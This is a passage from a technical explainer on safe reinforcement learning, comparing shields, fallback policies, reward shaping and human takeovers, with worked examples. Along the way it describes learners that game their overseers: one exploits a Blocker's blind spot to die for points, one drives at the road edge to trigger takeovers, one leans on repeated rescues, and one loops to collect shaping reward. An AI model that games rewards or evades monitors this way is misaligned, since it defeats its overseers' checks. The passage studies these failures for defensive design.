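Driving over the edge scores 2.25 if it is worth −10 and the best move is worth 8. The program then multiplies each action's average score over all tasks by a measure of consistency between 0 and 1. An action that scores 1 in each of three tasks keeps its average of 1, while one that scores 3, 0 and 0 has its average reduced from 1 to 0.33. The consistency measure therefore helps distinguish driving over the edge, which is always bad, from moving in a direction that is bad only for reaching one charger.

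For actions above a threshold, the program reconstructs the rewards from the old action values and uses them to learn a new value function $Q_P$, which serves as the prior. When the learner proposes an exploratory action in a later task, the program compares that action's $Q_P$ with the average over all actions in that state. If the action is below average, the program usually replaces it with a random action whose value is at least average. Suppose $Q_P$ is −1 for north and 0 for the other three moves. The average is −0.25, so the program rejects north and allows the rest. If east were also mildly dangerous, at −0.2, the average would be −0.3 and the program would still allow east.

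Karimpanal and colleagues report that their method explored more safely than established algorithms, with both discrete and continuous actions. In simple grids, the prior also carried over to similar environments. However, the robot had to solve the earlier tasks without the prior's protection.

### Narrow data and early settling

A suggestion that helps the robot find one solution sooner can make a better one harder to find. Suppose the ten-choice task has a second solution worth 10 instead of 1, which requires the opposite option at each of the last five choices. Random play finds each solution once in 1,024 episodes. With the soft suggestion that favours the ordinary solution, the robot finds that one in 35% of episodes and the better one in about one episode in 169,000. PPO will have made the ordinary solution much more likely long before the robot finds the better one. Withdrawing the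 suggestion then doesn't help, because the network itself now gives the ordinary solution's choices a higher probability.

Jiang and colleagues had a related problem with the rocket, where the guide usually failed. A late handover therefore often left the rocket in a hopeless state, while an early one left the learner with too much to discover. PPO could then stop exploring too soon, so they had to choose the size of the entropy bonus carefully. A guide can also waste time by visiting the wrong states. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze, which could make learning slower than random exploration.

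### What a count of steps leaves out

Researchers usually measure sample efficiency by counting the steps that the learner takes in the environment, which can omit much of the experience behind a result. In the maze tests of Uchendu and colleagues, the largest set of recordings contained a million steps, as many as the learner then took in practice. In the rocket experiment, each PPO batch held 20,000 steps by the learner, in addition to the guide's steps. For Karimpanal and colleagues, the count leaves out the training on earlier tasks.

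The ranking of methods also depends on the measure used. In the grasping tests, a falling $h$ led to faster early learning than a random one, but both reached similar final success rates. The falling $h$ would therefore look better on average return during training than in a comparison of final policies.

Human effort has to be measured separately, for example by counting interventions, as Plisnier and colleagues do when they compare advice with punishments. That count leaves out the time a person spends watching the robot to know when to intervene. A fixed rule needs no supervision, but someone has to write and test it.

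Whether a guide is worth writing depends on how long each step takes. The rocket simulator ran 100 million steps in five hours, so a guide that saved 10 million steps would save half an hour, which may be less than the time needed to write it. On a robot that takes ten actions a second, saving 10 million steps would save almost twelve days of continuous operation.

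## What blending guarantees about safety during training

A suggestion can make an unsafe action unlikely at each step and still leave it almost certain over a whole run. If the combined policy gives an unsafe action a probability of 1% at every step, the chance of taking it at least once in 500 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} = 0.993.$$

To bring that chance down to 1%, the probability per step would have to be about one in 50,000. To keep it at 1% over a training run of 200,000 steps, the probability per step would have to be one in 20 million. Even if the probability starts this low, it may rise during training, because the network can learn to override the human-specified policy when the blend doesn't strictly enforce it.

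A prohibition rules out an action only for the current step. Suppose the table robot drives towards the edge at 50 centimetres per second and can slow down by 100 centimetres per second every second. It needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, or 17.5 if it takes a tenth of a second to react. If a rule forbids driving forward only within 10 centimetres of the edge, the robot can obey it at every step and still fall.

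### What a hard guarantee needs

A hard guarantee means that the robot never reaches an unsafe state during training, provided certain assumptions hold. This guarantee requires a fallback policy that is safe from every state the learner can reach, and a monitor that correctly recognizes those states and hands over control in time.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can start there and avoid every unsafe state. The robot begins in a recoverable state. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the network's action would lead to another recoverable state. If it would, the robot executes the action; otherwise the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable by definition. The robot therefore stays in recoverable states whatever the network proposes, so the guarantee can hold from the first step of training. In the braking example, a robot moving at 50 centimetres per second is in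 a recoverable state 20 centimetres from the edge, but not at 12 centimetres.

### Verified and planned fallbacks

The monitor needs a model of the machine to make this check. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, use a worst-case model $P^{\#}(s,a)$, which gives the set of all states that could follow an action. Their system, REVEL, uses a verification program to find a set of states $\phi$ that includes the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones, and has no exit while the fallback is in control. The robot then executes

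$$a = \begin{cases} a_L & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, a_L) \subseteq \phi, \\ a_H & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose each move carries the table robot between 4 and 6 centimetres, and $\phi$ contains every position at least 10 centimetres from the edge. If the robot is 15 centimetres from the edge, a move towards it could leave the robot at 9, so the fallback takes over. At 16 centimetres, the same move is allowed. A model that used only the average move of 5 centimetres would have allowed the move from both positions.

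REVEL verifies its fallback policy, which is simpler than the network and made up of linear controllers for different regions of states. It never has to verify the network, which the tools of the time could not do within half an hour for any of the test networks. After each round of network training, REVEL fits new controllers that imitate the network as closely as they can while remaining provably safe. The fallback can therefore become less cautious during training.

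Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. They compared it with DDPG, which received a penalty for violations, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost. Both had violations in eight of the ten tasks. CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum, and DDPG averaged 4,956 in a car-racing task. REVEL roughly matched or outperformed DDPG on seven tasks, and outperformed a version with a fixed fallback on four. However, updating the fallback took 74% to 97% of training time in eight tasks, and the researchers had to build every worst-case model by hand.

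Model predictive shielding avoids computing $\phi$ in advance. At each step, it simulates the network's action followed by several steps of the fallback, and allows the action if the robot ends up somewhere it can safely stay, such as at a standstill. However, a fallback that only brakes can keep stopping the robot in front of the same obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a planner. When the network's action fails the check, the planner searches five steps ahead for a more rewarding way to continue, using the learner's value estimates to account for later rewards. Every state in the plan must be recoverable. If the planner finds no such plan, the fallback takes over.

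In eight tasks with moving obstacles, the safety system intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode with the planner and 124.1 times without it. In one version of the hardest task, which required passing through two rotating gates, the return was 13.0 with the planner and −0.9 without it. The benefit varied, and in one task interventions fell only from 145 to 105 per episode.

These results depend on a perfect model of an environment without randomness, which a real robot would not have. Planning also took 0.4 seconds per step on average, too slow for a robot that chooses ten actions a second. Banerjee and colleagues note that their code was not optimized and that a faster programming language and parallel computation would speed it up.

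### SOOPER's rule for falling back

Wendl and colleagues begin with an imperfect model and improve it with data from the robot. Their method, SOOPER, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, combines a cautious policy $\pi_H$ with a learned policy $\pi_L$. The cautious policy is trained in a simulator or on recorded data, with extra caution where the model may be wrong. Several neural networks predict the robot's next state, and their disagreement, $\sigma$, measures the uncertainty of the prediction.

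As the first section described, $\pi_H$ takes over when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost reaches the budget $d$. The program calculates this total before each action:

$$\Phi_t = c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t), \qquad Q_c(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \big(c_{t+k} + \lambda\,\sigma_{t+k}\big)\Big].$$

The forecast assumes that the robot takes the network's action $a_t$ now and follows $\pi_H$ from then on. The term $\lambda\sigma$ penalizes uncertainty at every step. The safety proof requires $\pi_H to stay in control until the episode ends once it takes over.

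Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 1, the cost so far is 0.4 and the model predicts a further cost of 0.3. If the uncertainty penalty is 0.5, the total is 1.2 and $\pi_H$ takes over. If data from similar states later reduces the penalty to 0.1, the total is 0.8 and the network's action is allowed. The learner can therefore do more as the model improves. It can enter states that $\pi_H$ would avoid, as long as $\pi_H$ could take over from there without exceeding the budget.

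### Why the simulated episodes end early

The learned policy trains inside the learned model, where accidents do no damage. It receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which encourages it to collect useful data when it later controls the real robot. If it chooses an action that would trigger the fallback, the simulated episode ends with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what $\pi_H$ would earn from that state.

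Suppose an unsafe shortcut is worth 10, the best safe route is worth 7, and $\pi_H$ would take a detour worth 4. If simulated episodes continued after an unsafe action, the learner would choose the shortcut. On the real robot, $\pi_H$ would then take over and follow the detour, worth only 4. Ending the episode gives the shortcut a value of 4 in simulation too, so the learner chooses the safe route. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn this because the simulated task no longer has a separate cost limit.

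To test this, Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pole and driving a race car. Costs remained high without early endings, but with them, costs fell and the robot used $\pi_H$ less often as training progressed.

### SOOPER's two theorems

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

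- Random disturbances are independent, follow a bell curve and simply add to the next state.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they can change.
- The model's error margins contain the true dynamics for every state and action.
- The cautious policy meets the cost limit under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. From any state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best policy within the budget.

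Even if all of this holds, a limit on expected cost still allows some accidents, and discounting loosens the limit for accidents late in an episode. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$. A fall at step 200 counts as 0.13, so it could happen in about 7% of episodes without exceeding the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work.

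The second theorem concerns *regret*, the total return lost during training compared with always using the best policy within the budget. After $N$ episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. In general $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the bound implies that the average loss goes to zero only if $\Gamma^{7/2}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$.

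The loss shrinks as the model becomes more accurate because the cautious policy, $\pi_H$, takes over from the best policy less often. The proof assumes that the best policy leaves some of the budget unused and that $\pi_H$ has no higher expected cost than the best policy. If the second assumption is false, SOOPER may instead learn the best policy among those from which $\pi_H$ can still take over without exceeding the budget.

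### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

No proof shows that the neural networks' error margins always contain the true values, so the theorems do not fully cover the working program. Wendl and colleagues therefore tested it on five simulated tasks with five random seeds each. They trained the cautious policies on altered physics to imitate the gap between a simulator and a real machine. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in every task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. They estimated costs by averaging over 128 trajectories, which can hide a few with high costs.

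SOOPER also stayed within its limits when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, even though the cautious policies had trained without these errors. In another test, where the robot had to reach a target half the original size, a handwritten fallback that braked was also safe, but the robot learned more slowly with it. When the learned policy started from scratch instead of from the cautious policy, it failed to converge within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. A good suggested policy can therefore help as a starting point for learning as well as a fallback.

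A real remote-controlled car had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal, making 60 decisions a second. In five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the return of a cautious policy trained in simulation, while keeping costs within the limit. It also improved on a cautious policy trained on 25,000 steps of recorded driving, about ten minutes. However, the cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could hit a tyre gently and still stay within the limit.

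### Learning only from a safe policy's data

In Safe-Support Q-Learning, Lim and colleagues avoid the handover problem by letting only $\pi_H$ control the robot during training. The learner trains on the data this produces. $\pi_H$ therefore has to vary its actions enough to give the learner data on alternatives, while staying within the safe states.

Learning from such data has a known problem. The robot never tries unsafe actions, so errors in their estimated values go uncorrected. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimated value in the next state, which may belong to an action that nobody has tested. Lim and colleagues replace this maximum with an average that gives less weight to actions $\pi_H$ rarely takes:

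$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_H(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the tested actions are all worth 1, an untested action has a mistaken estimate of 5, and $\pi_H$ gives the untested action a probability of 0.01. Ordinary Q-learning would value the next state at 5. The formula gives 1.43 with $\lambda = 1$ but 4.5 with $\lambda = 0.1$, so a small $\lambda$ offers little protection against this error.

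After learning the values, the program computes the final policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_H(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

This is the product rule with $Q/\lambda$ as the logits. For discrete actions, both formulas use a slightly smoothed version of $\pi_H$ that gives every action some probability. The smoothing does not affect the robot during training, but it can make the final policy dangerous. Suppose the table robot has never moved north from a square at the northern edge, so the value of that move is still its initial 0. If the other three moves each have a value of −0.5, $\lambda = 0.1$ and the smoothed probability of north is 0.01, the final policy goes north 60% of the time. A designer can prevent this by restoring the zero probability before using the policy.

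Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes, and on cart-pole, with five seeds each. On FrozenLake, it learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning given the same suggested policy, and both outperformed that policy. On cart-pole with discrete actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. With continuous actions, it learned steadily when the suggested policy came from a controller but performed poorly when that policy imitated recorded data. At similar returns, its learned policies generally kept the pole closer to upright than those of the other methods, but this measures the safety of the learned policies, not of data collection.

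The methods offer different kinds of protection:

| Method | Protection during training | Main assumption | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | No unsafe states, even in the worst case | Correct worst-case model | Return, computing time, other methods' violations |
| Dynamic model predictive shielding | No unsafe states | Exact model without randomness | Return, interventions |
| SOOPER | Expected cost within a budget | Safe prior policy, reliable error margins | Return, average cost |
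| Safe-Support Q-Learning | Only the suggested policy acts | That policy stays in safe states | Return, value errors, pole angle |

### Safe alone but unsafe when mixed

A proof that a fallback is safe when it has full control does not apply when it shares control. Suppose the table robot approaches the edge at 30 centimetres per second, and the fallback starts braking 5 centimetres away. With full braking, the robot stops after 4.5 centimetres. If the program averages full braking equally with the action of a network that neither accelerates nor brakes, the braking force halves, and the robot falls because it now needs 9 centimetres to stop. AutoSafe avoids this at the boundary of its safe region, where it gives its controller full control.

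Giving the fallback full control does not help if it happens too late. At 60 centimetres per second, the same fallback would need 18 centimetres to stop the robot, which is more than the distance available. Testing the fallback alone may not reveal this problem, since the fallback may never drive the robot that fast.

To distinguish these failures, the training log should record both proposed actions, the executed action, the weight $w$ and the robot's state. Accidents at intermediate weights suggest a problem with mixing the two actions, especially if a simulation from the same state shows that the fallback alone would have been safe. Accidents shortly after the fallback takes over completely suggest that it began too late or could not handle the state.

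### A monitor that misses a hazard

A monitor can work as designed and still miss a danger the designer left out. For example, it may check the robot's distance from the edge but not whether a cup is in the way. The designer may also have assumed a dry table, when a wet one doubles the braking distance. Anderson and colleagues warn that a proof can create false confidence if the user describes the environment or the safety requirement incorrectly.

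If the monitor cannot detect a hazard, the clearest sign in the log is an accident with no preceding intervention and a large reported safety margin. The program needs a separate way to detect accidents, such as a collision sensor, because the monitor may also fail to record the accident. Without one, a low number of interventions could mean either that the learner has become safe or that the monitor is not detecting the danger.

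Prediction errors can provide an earlier warning. If a worst-case model is correct, the next state always lies within the predicted set, so a single reliable measurement outside it disproves the model. For a model with 95% error margins, about 5% of measurements should fall outside them. If 20% do, the margins are too narrow and the monitor may hand over control too late.

### A learner that relies on rescue

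A network may never learn to avoid dangerous actions that the controller always blocks. If a rescue loses little reward, the network can do well by driving straight at the edge and letting the controller turn the robot. The robot stays safe as long as the controller works, but each rescue is another chance for it to fail. If one rescue in 1,000 fails, 124 rescues per episode lead to an accident in about 12% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for 25 rescues.

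The typical sign is that interventions per episode stay high or rise while the return improves or levels off. Banerjee and colleagues often saw this with ordinary model predictive shielding. As the learner explored less and headed more directly for the goal, obstacles blocked it more often and the fallback intervened repeatedly. With the planner, interventions fell during training in the gate tasks for which they show learning curves. Their program also recorded a large penalty for each rejected action, which gave the learner an incentive to avoid triggering the fallback.

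The total number of interventions can be misleading if the learner starts visiting more difficult states, so designers should also compare the intervention rate in similar states at different points in training.

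## Comparison with reward shaping, penalties and other guidance

A suggested policy is one way to pass a person's knowledge to a learner. A designer can also put the knowledge in the reward, penalize the network for departing from a suggestion, record demonstrations, or have someone watch the robot and take over before it makes a mistake. Some of these methods change the action the robot is about to take, while others only change what the network learns from it.

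### Potential-based reward shaping

Suppose a designer gives the table robot an extra reward of 1 for every move that brings it closer to the charger. Driving straight there in eight moves now earns 17.3 instead of 9.3. But shuttling between two squares for 100 moves earns 40, from 50 bonuses minus 10 for the moves. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that a learner they rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents this accumulation, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, it can still change which route earns the most reward.

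Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how promising it is, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ moves, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These terms cancel:

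$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Shaping therefore changes all returns from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. For example, the squares three, two and one moves from the charger could have potentials of 7, 8 and 9, with $\gamma = 1$. A robot that drives straight to the charger from the farthest of these squares earns shaping rewards of 1, 1 and −9, a total of −7. If it goes back and forth on the way, it gains 1 and loses 1, so the total is still −7.

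*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potentials must be zero because no later move exists to subtract them. If falling off the table beside the charger had a potential of 9, the robot would keep that reward. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task.

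*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that, for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping produces the same updates as initializing the estimates with values based on the potentials, so it gives learning a head start. The effect on PPO is similar. Shaping lowers both the return from a state and the state's value by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage stays the same. With a perfect critic, shaping would have no effect on PPO's updates, so it can help only while the critic is inaccurate.

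A reward cannot stop an action before it happens. An untrained network gives the four moves equal probability, so the robot has a 25% chance of driving off the table on its first move from a square beside the edge, whatever the potentials are.

Potentials are also awkward for expressing advice about actions, because they rate states. Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary rewards, including a person's feedback, into potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues found this conversion can still change the best policy. They instead add the extra reward directly and shrink it to zero by the end of training.

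The guarantee extends to potentials that change over time, but changing rewards can make learning harder. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive methods and concludes that the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability is unresolved.

### Choosing the size of a safety penalty

A designer can also subtract a fixed amount for each unsafe event, such as the 10 points for a fall. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change the best policy. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every move loses 1 point, an unsafe state is one move away and the goal is two moves away. If entering the unsafe state loses only the usual 1 point, the best policy is to go there, because that ends the episode sooner. Avoiding it becomes the best policy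 only if the penalty for entering it is greater than 2 points.

For tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state, they derive a penalty large enough for any rewards within a known range:

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} < (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

Here $D$ is the largest average number of moves a policy can take to finish, and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. On a table of 40 squares with deterministic moves, $D$ is at most 40 and $C = 1$. With rewards between −0.1 and 10, a penalty of just over 404 is enough.

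A penalty of 10 is enough for the table robot, because it can reach the charger safely from any square and earn more than it would by falling. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that the best policy is always unsafe with a penalty below the formula's value is therefore too strong. The formula gives a worst-case value, and they also find that larger penalties slow learning.

In practice, their program estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the learner has seen. If outcomes are random, the estimate rises gradually as the learner enters unsafe states by accident. The final policy may be safe, but the learner has to have accidents to find the right penalty.

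### Penalizing departures from the suggestion

A designer can instead keep the suggested policy but use it only in the training objective. The network chooses every action, and training subtracts a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the suggestion. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single decision with rewards $r(a)$, the objective is

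$$\sum_a \pi_L(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \eta \sum_a \pi_L(a)\log\frac{\pi_L(a)}{\pi_H(a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi_L(a) \propto \pi_H(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\eta}.$$

Take the earlier example in which the right action pays 1, the wrong one pays 0, and a mistaken suggestion gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The best policy under the penalty depends heavily on $\eta$:

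| Penalty strength $\eta$ | Probability of the right action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.7% |

At any strength above about 0.22, the learner keeps favoring the wrong action no matter how long it trains. The strength must also match the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on this policy as dividing $\eta$ by ten.

As in Safe-Support Q-Learning, this is the product rule with fixed logits, which here are $r/\eta$. If training can change the logits, the learner can overcome the suggestion entirely.

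The two methods also differ before any training. If the suggestion is mistaken, an untrained network tries the right action 1% of the time under the product rule and 50% of the time under the penalty, so the penalty exposes the mistake sooner. But when the suggestion is correct, the network takes the right action 99% of the time under the product rule and still only 50% under the penalty. The penalty therefore gives the robot no protection at the beginning, unless the network starts as a copy of $\pi_H$. Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning commonly start with a copy of the original model and use this same penalty to keep the new model close to it.

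A prohibition doesn't work as a penalty of this kind, because the penalty is infinite whenever $\pi_H$ gives an action zero probability and the network gives it a nonzero probability.

### SPACE

The right strength for the penalty depends on the quality of the suggestion, which the designer may not know in advance. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, replace the penalty with a limit on the distance from $\pi_H$ and adjust it during training. They don't assume that $\pi_H$ is safe. Their method, SPACE, updates the network in three steps:

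1. Take a small step that raises the expected return.
2. If the new policy is further than a distance $h$ from $\pi_H$, move it to the nearest policy within that distance.
3. If its expected cost is above the safety limit, move it to the nearest policy that meets the limit.

The distance $h$ starts small. It grows whenever the cost has risen or the return has fallen since the last update, by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the cost and its limit. With a limit of 1, a cost of 3 increases $h$ by four times as much as a cost of 2. A poor suggestion loses influence faster than a good one because following it raises the cost or lowers the return.

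Yang, Rosca and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. They report that it earned 40% more reward on average than the methods they compared it with and had a tenth as many constraint violations. In a car-racing task, the suggested policy came from human demonstrations and scored only about 5. SPACE stayed close to that policy at first and then moved away. In another task, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with an adjustable distance from the suggested policy as with a fixed one.

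The comparison included existing constrained methods combined with divergence penalties, whose weights were either fixed or fading. The fixed penalties kept the racing policy too close to the poor suggestion. The result for fading weights is less clear because the weight may not have faded. According to the paper, the program raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1 after each update, but the paper also gives the weight as 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

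SPACE changes only the network's updates, not the robot's next action, so an untrained network controls the robot in the first episodes. Its constraints included limits on how often a car brakes and how long a traffic light stays red. A few early violations of such limits are tolerable, but a robot that must not fall even once needs protection starting with its first action.

### Advice against punishment in Five Rooms

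Plisnier and colleagues (2018) made the most direct comparison between advice and added rewards. They used a grid of 29 by 27 squares, divided into five rooms with doors one square wide. The learner started in one corner, received 100 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, and lost 0.1 for each step. An episode ended at the goal or after 500 steps, and the shortest route took 54 steps.

The learner chose among five high-level actions. Four each took it to a particular door, and the fifth took it to the goal. If the chosen action did not apply in the current room, the learner moved to a random neighbouring square.

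A program simulated the human, using a function inspired by a small sample of people who had given advice to a learner. In the advice condition, the program named the correct action before the learner chose, and the product rule turned this advice into a directive. In the reward condition, the program added −5 to the reward after a wrong action and 0 after a right one. A third learner received no help.

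In the first test, the program helped with 5% of the choices in both conditions, or about 1,000 times over 1,000 episodes. The added reward made no detectable difference early in training ($p = 0.419$) but improved returns slightly towards the end ($p = 0.007$). Advice raised returns from the start ($p = 0.001$), and the advised learner stayed ahead of the other two throughout.

In the second test, the program helped with every choice until it reached a fixed limit. One learner received 700 pieces of advice and the other received 10,000 punishments. The punished learner's performance dipped slightly when the punishments ended, then levelled off. The advised learner eventually caught up and finished marginally ahead. The count of 10,000 leaves out the correct actions that a real person would have had to watch and approve.

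These results come from a single gridworld with a simulated adviser that, unlike a real person, already knew the best policy and answered instantly. The added reward was also not potential-based. The best policy still remained optimal because the adviser punished only wrong actions, but a potential that rewarded progress through the rooms might have helped the learner more.

The punishment may have been too weak in the first test. At a rate of 5%, a wrong choice reduced the learner's reward by only 0.25 on average, compared with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. Plisnier and colleagues report no results for larger punishments.

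The second test has a different problem. The policy gradient is zero for any step under a directive (see the section on training), so if every choice was a directive until the 700 pieces ran out, the network should have learned nothing during that time. Its later success would come from ordinary learning after the advice stopped. Comparison with an unadvised learner in the same test would have settled this, but the paper describes none. The first test does not have this problem, because the learner made 95% of the choices itself and the advice helped those choices lead to the goal.

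### Blocking a bad action or only punishing it

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues compared blocking with punishment on three Atari games. They treated three events as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over supervision permanently.

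The penalty-only learner had the same human protection at first. After that, it was penalized for catastrophic actions, but nothing blocked them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return from an entire episode, so no reward gained through a catastrophe could outweigh it.

With the Blocker, the learner had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame without supervision to 0.0001. The punished learner had far fewer catastrophes than one without supervision, but it kept having them in every game. In Space Invaders, this was partly because the program limited every reward to 1 or −1, so the penalty could not be large enough.

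For Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced the continuing catastrophes to forgetting. They measured how often the learner attempted a catastrophic action under the Blocker, with its training switched on and off:

| Choice of action | Training on | Training off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the policy | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Once the learner avoided the danger, it collected no more data about it, and later updates could undo what it had learned. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Later training can likewise undo the effect of any penalty that a network has to learn, but it cannot change a prohibition imposed from outside the network.

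The Blocker failed in a different way. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points. After 16 million frames, the learner began dying at a position at the top of the screen where an early version of the Blocker did not recognize the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

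Human time is the main cost. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about four and a half hours. If the learner had already been careful enough to attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, the same calculation gives 110 days.

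### Taking over the wheel

In driving, a supervisor can take control and show the learner how to get out of dangerous situations. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a trained policy as the supervisor. Its method, EGPO, executes the learner's action if the supervisor's policy gives it at least a minimum probability density, and otherwise executes the supervisor's action. The learner trains with SAC on all the resulting data and also tries to keep takeovers infrequent.

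Peng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of failures, but it is loose. Suppose the supervisor errs on at most 0.1% of steps, the discount factor is 0.99, the minimum density is 0.05 and the accepted actions cover an area of 1. With later failures discounted, the supervisor alone would have at most 0.1 failures, while the limit for the supervisor and the learned policy together is 12.

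In a driving simulator, collisions were rare during training. After about 200,000 steps, the learner drove without the supervisor and reached its destination in 85% of test episodes, compared with 86% for the supervisor. SAC and PPO with a penalty for collisions reached 68% and 41%. However, the supervisor had needed long training with PPO, and the comparison does not count the accidents during that training. Supervisors with success rates of 60% and 30% led to more accidents during training and lower returns.

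When Peng and colleagues replaced the takeover condition with fixed distances to other cars and the road's edge, success fell to 57%. They explain that it is hard to write rules for every dangerous situation. When they removed the incentive to avoid takeovers, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road to trigger a takeover, and it never reached its destination without the supervisor.

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), the supervisor is a person at a steering wheel who takes control when necessary. The learner, HACO, receives no reward from the task and learns to prefer the person's actions to the ones they replaced. It also receives a penalty at the start of each takeover that depends on the angle between the two actions, from 0 if they point the same way to 2 if they are opposite. When the penalty was constant,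 the car learned to stand still, because people sometimes intervened late and the learner was penalized for correct actions.

The table compares HACO with two learners that received a reward and a penalty for collisions:

| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24 | 69% |
| SAC with a penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
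| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |

HACO had about a ninetieth as many violations as SAC, mostly because it needed far fewer steps. Its rate of violations per step was about a third of SAC's. The person controlled the car for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, in a session of about 50 minutes. The averages cover three runs for HACO and five for the others, with one person per run, so a less attentive driver might get a different result. Li and colleagues note that HACO drives cautiously because people usually slow the car down when they take over.

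These experiments also tested demonstrations, which are safe to learn from because the network can train on recordings without driving. Li and colleagues recorded an hour of human driving, about 36,000 steps. A network trained to imitate it reached its destination in only 1% of test episodes, probably because small errors took the car into situations that the recordings did not cover. Peng and colleagues used 250,000 steps from the trained supervisor, and their imitating network reached its destination in 57% of test episodes. The demonstrators also differed, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

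The last table sets these methods beside the suggested policy:

| Method | What the person supplies | Acts before the action? | Can the learner overrule it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft suggestion, product rule | Action probabilities | Yes, by changing the odds | Yes | Slow learning if the suggestion is wrong |
| Directive or prohibition | A rule about actions | Yes | No | A mistake lasts until someone removes it |
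| Potential-based shaping | A rating of states | No | Yes, and the best policy stays the same | Accidents while learning |
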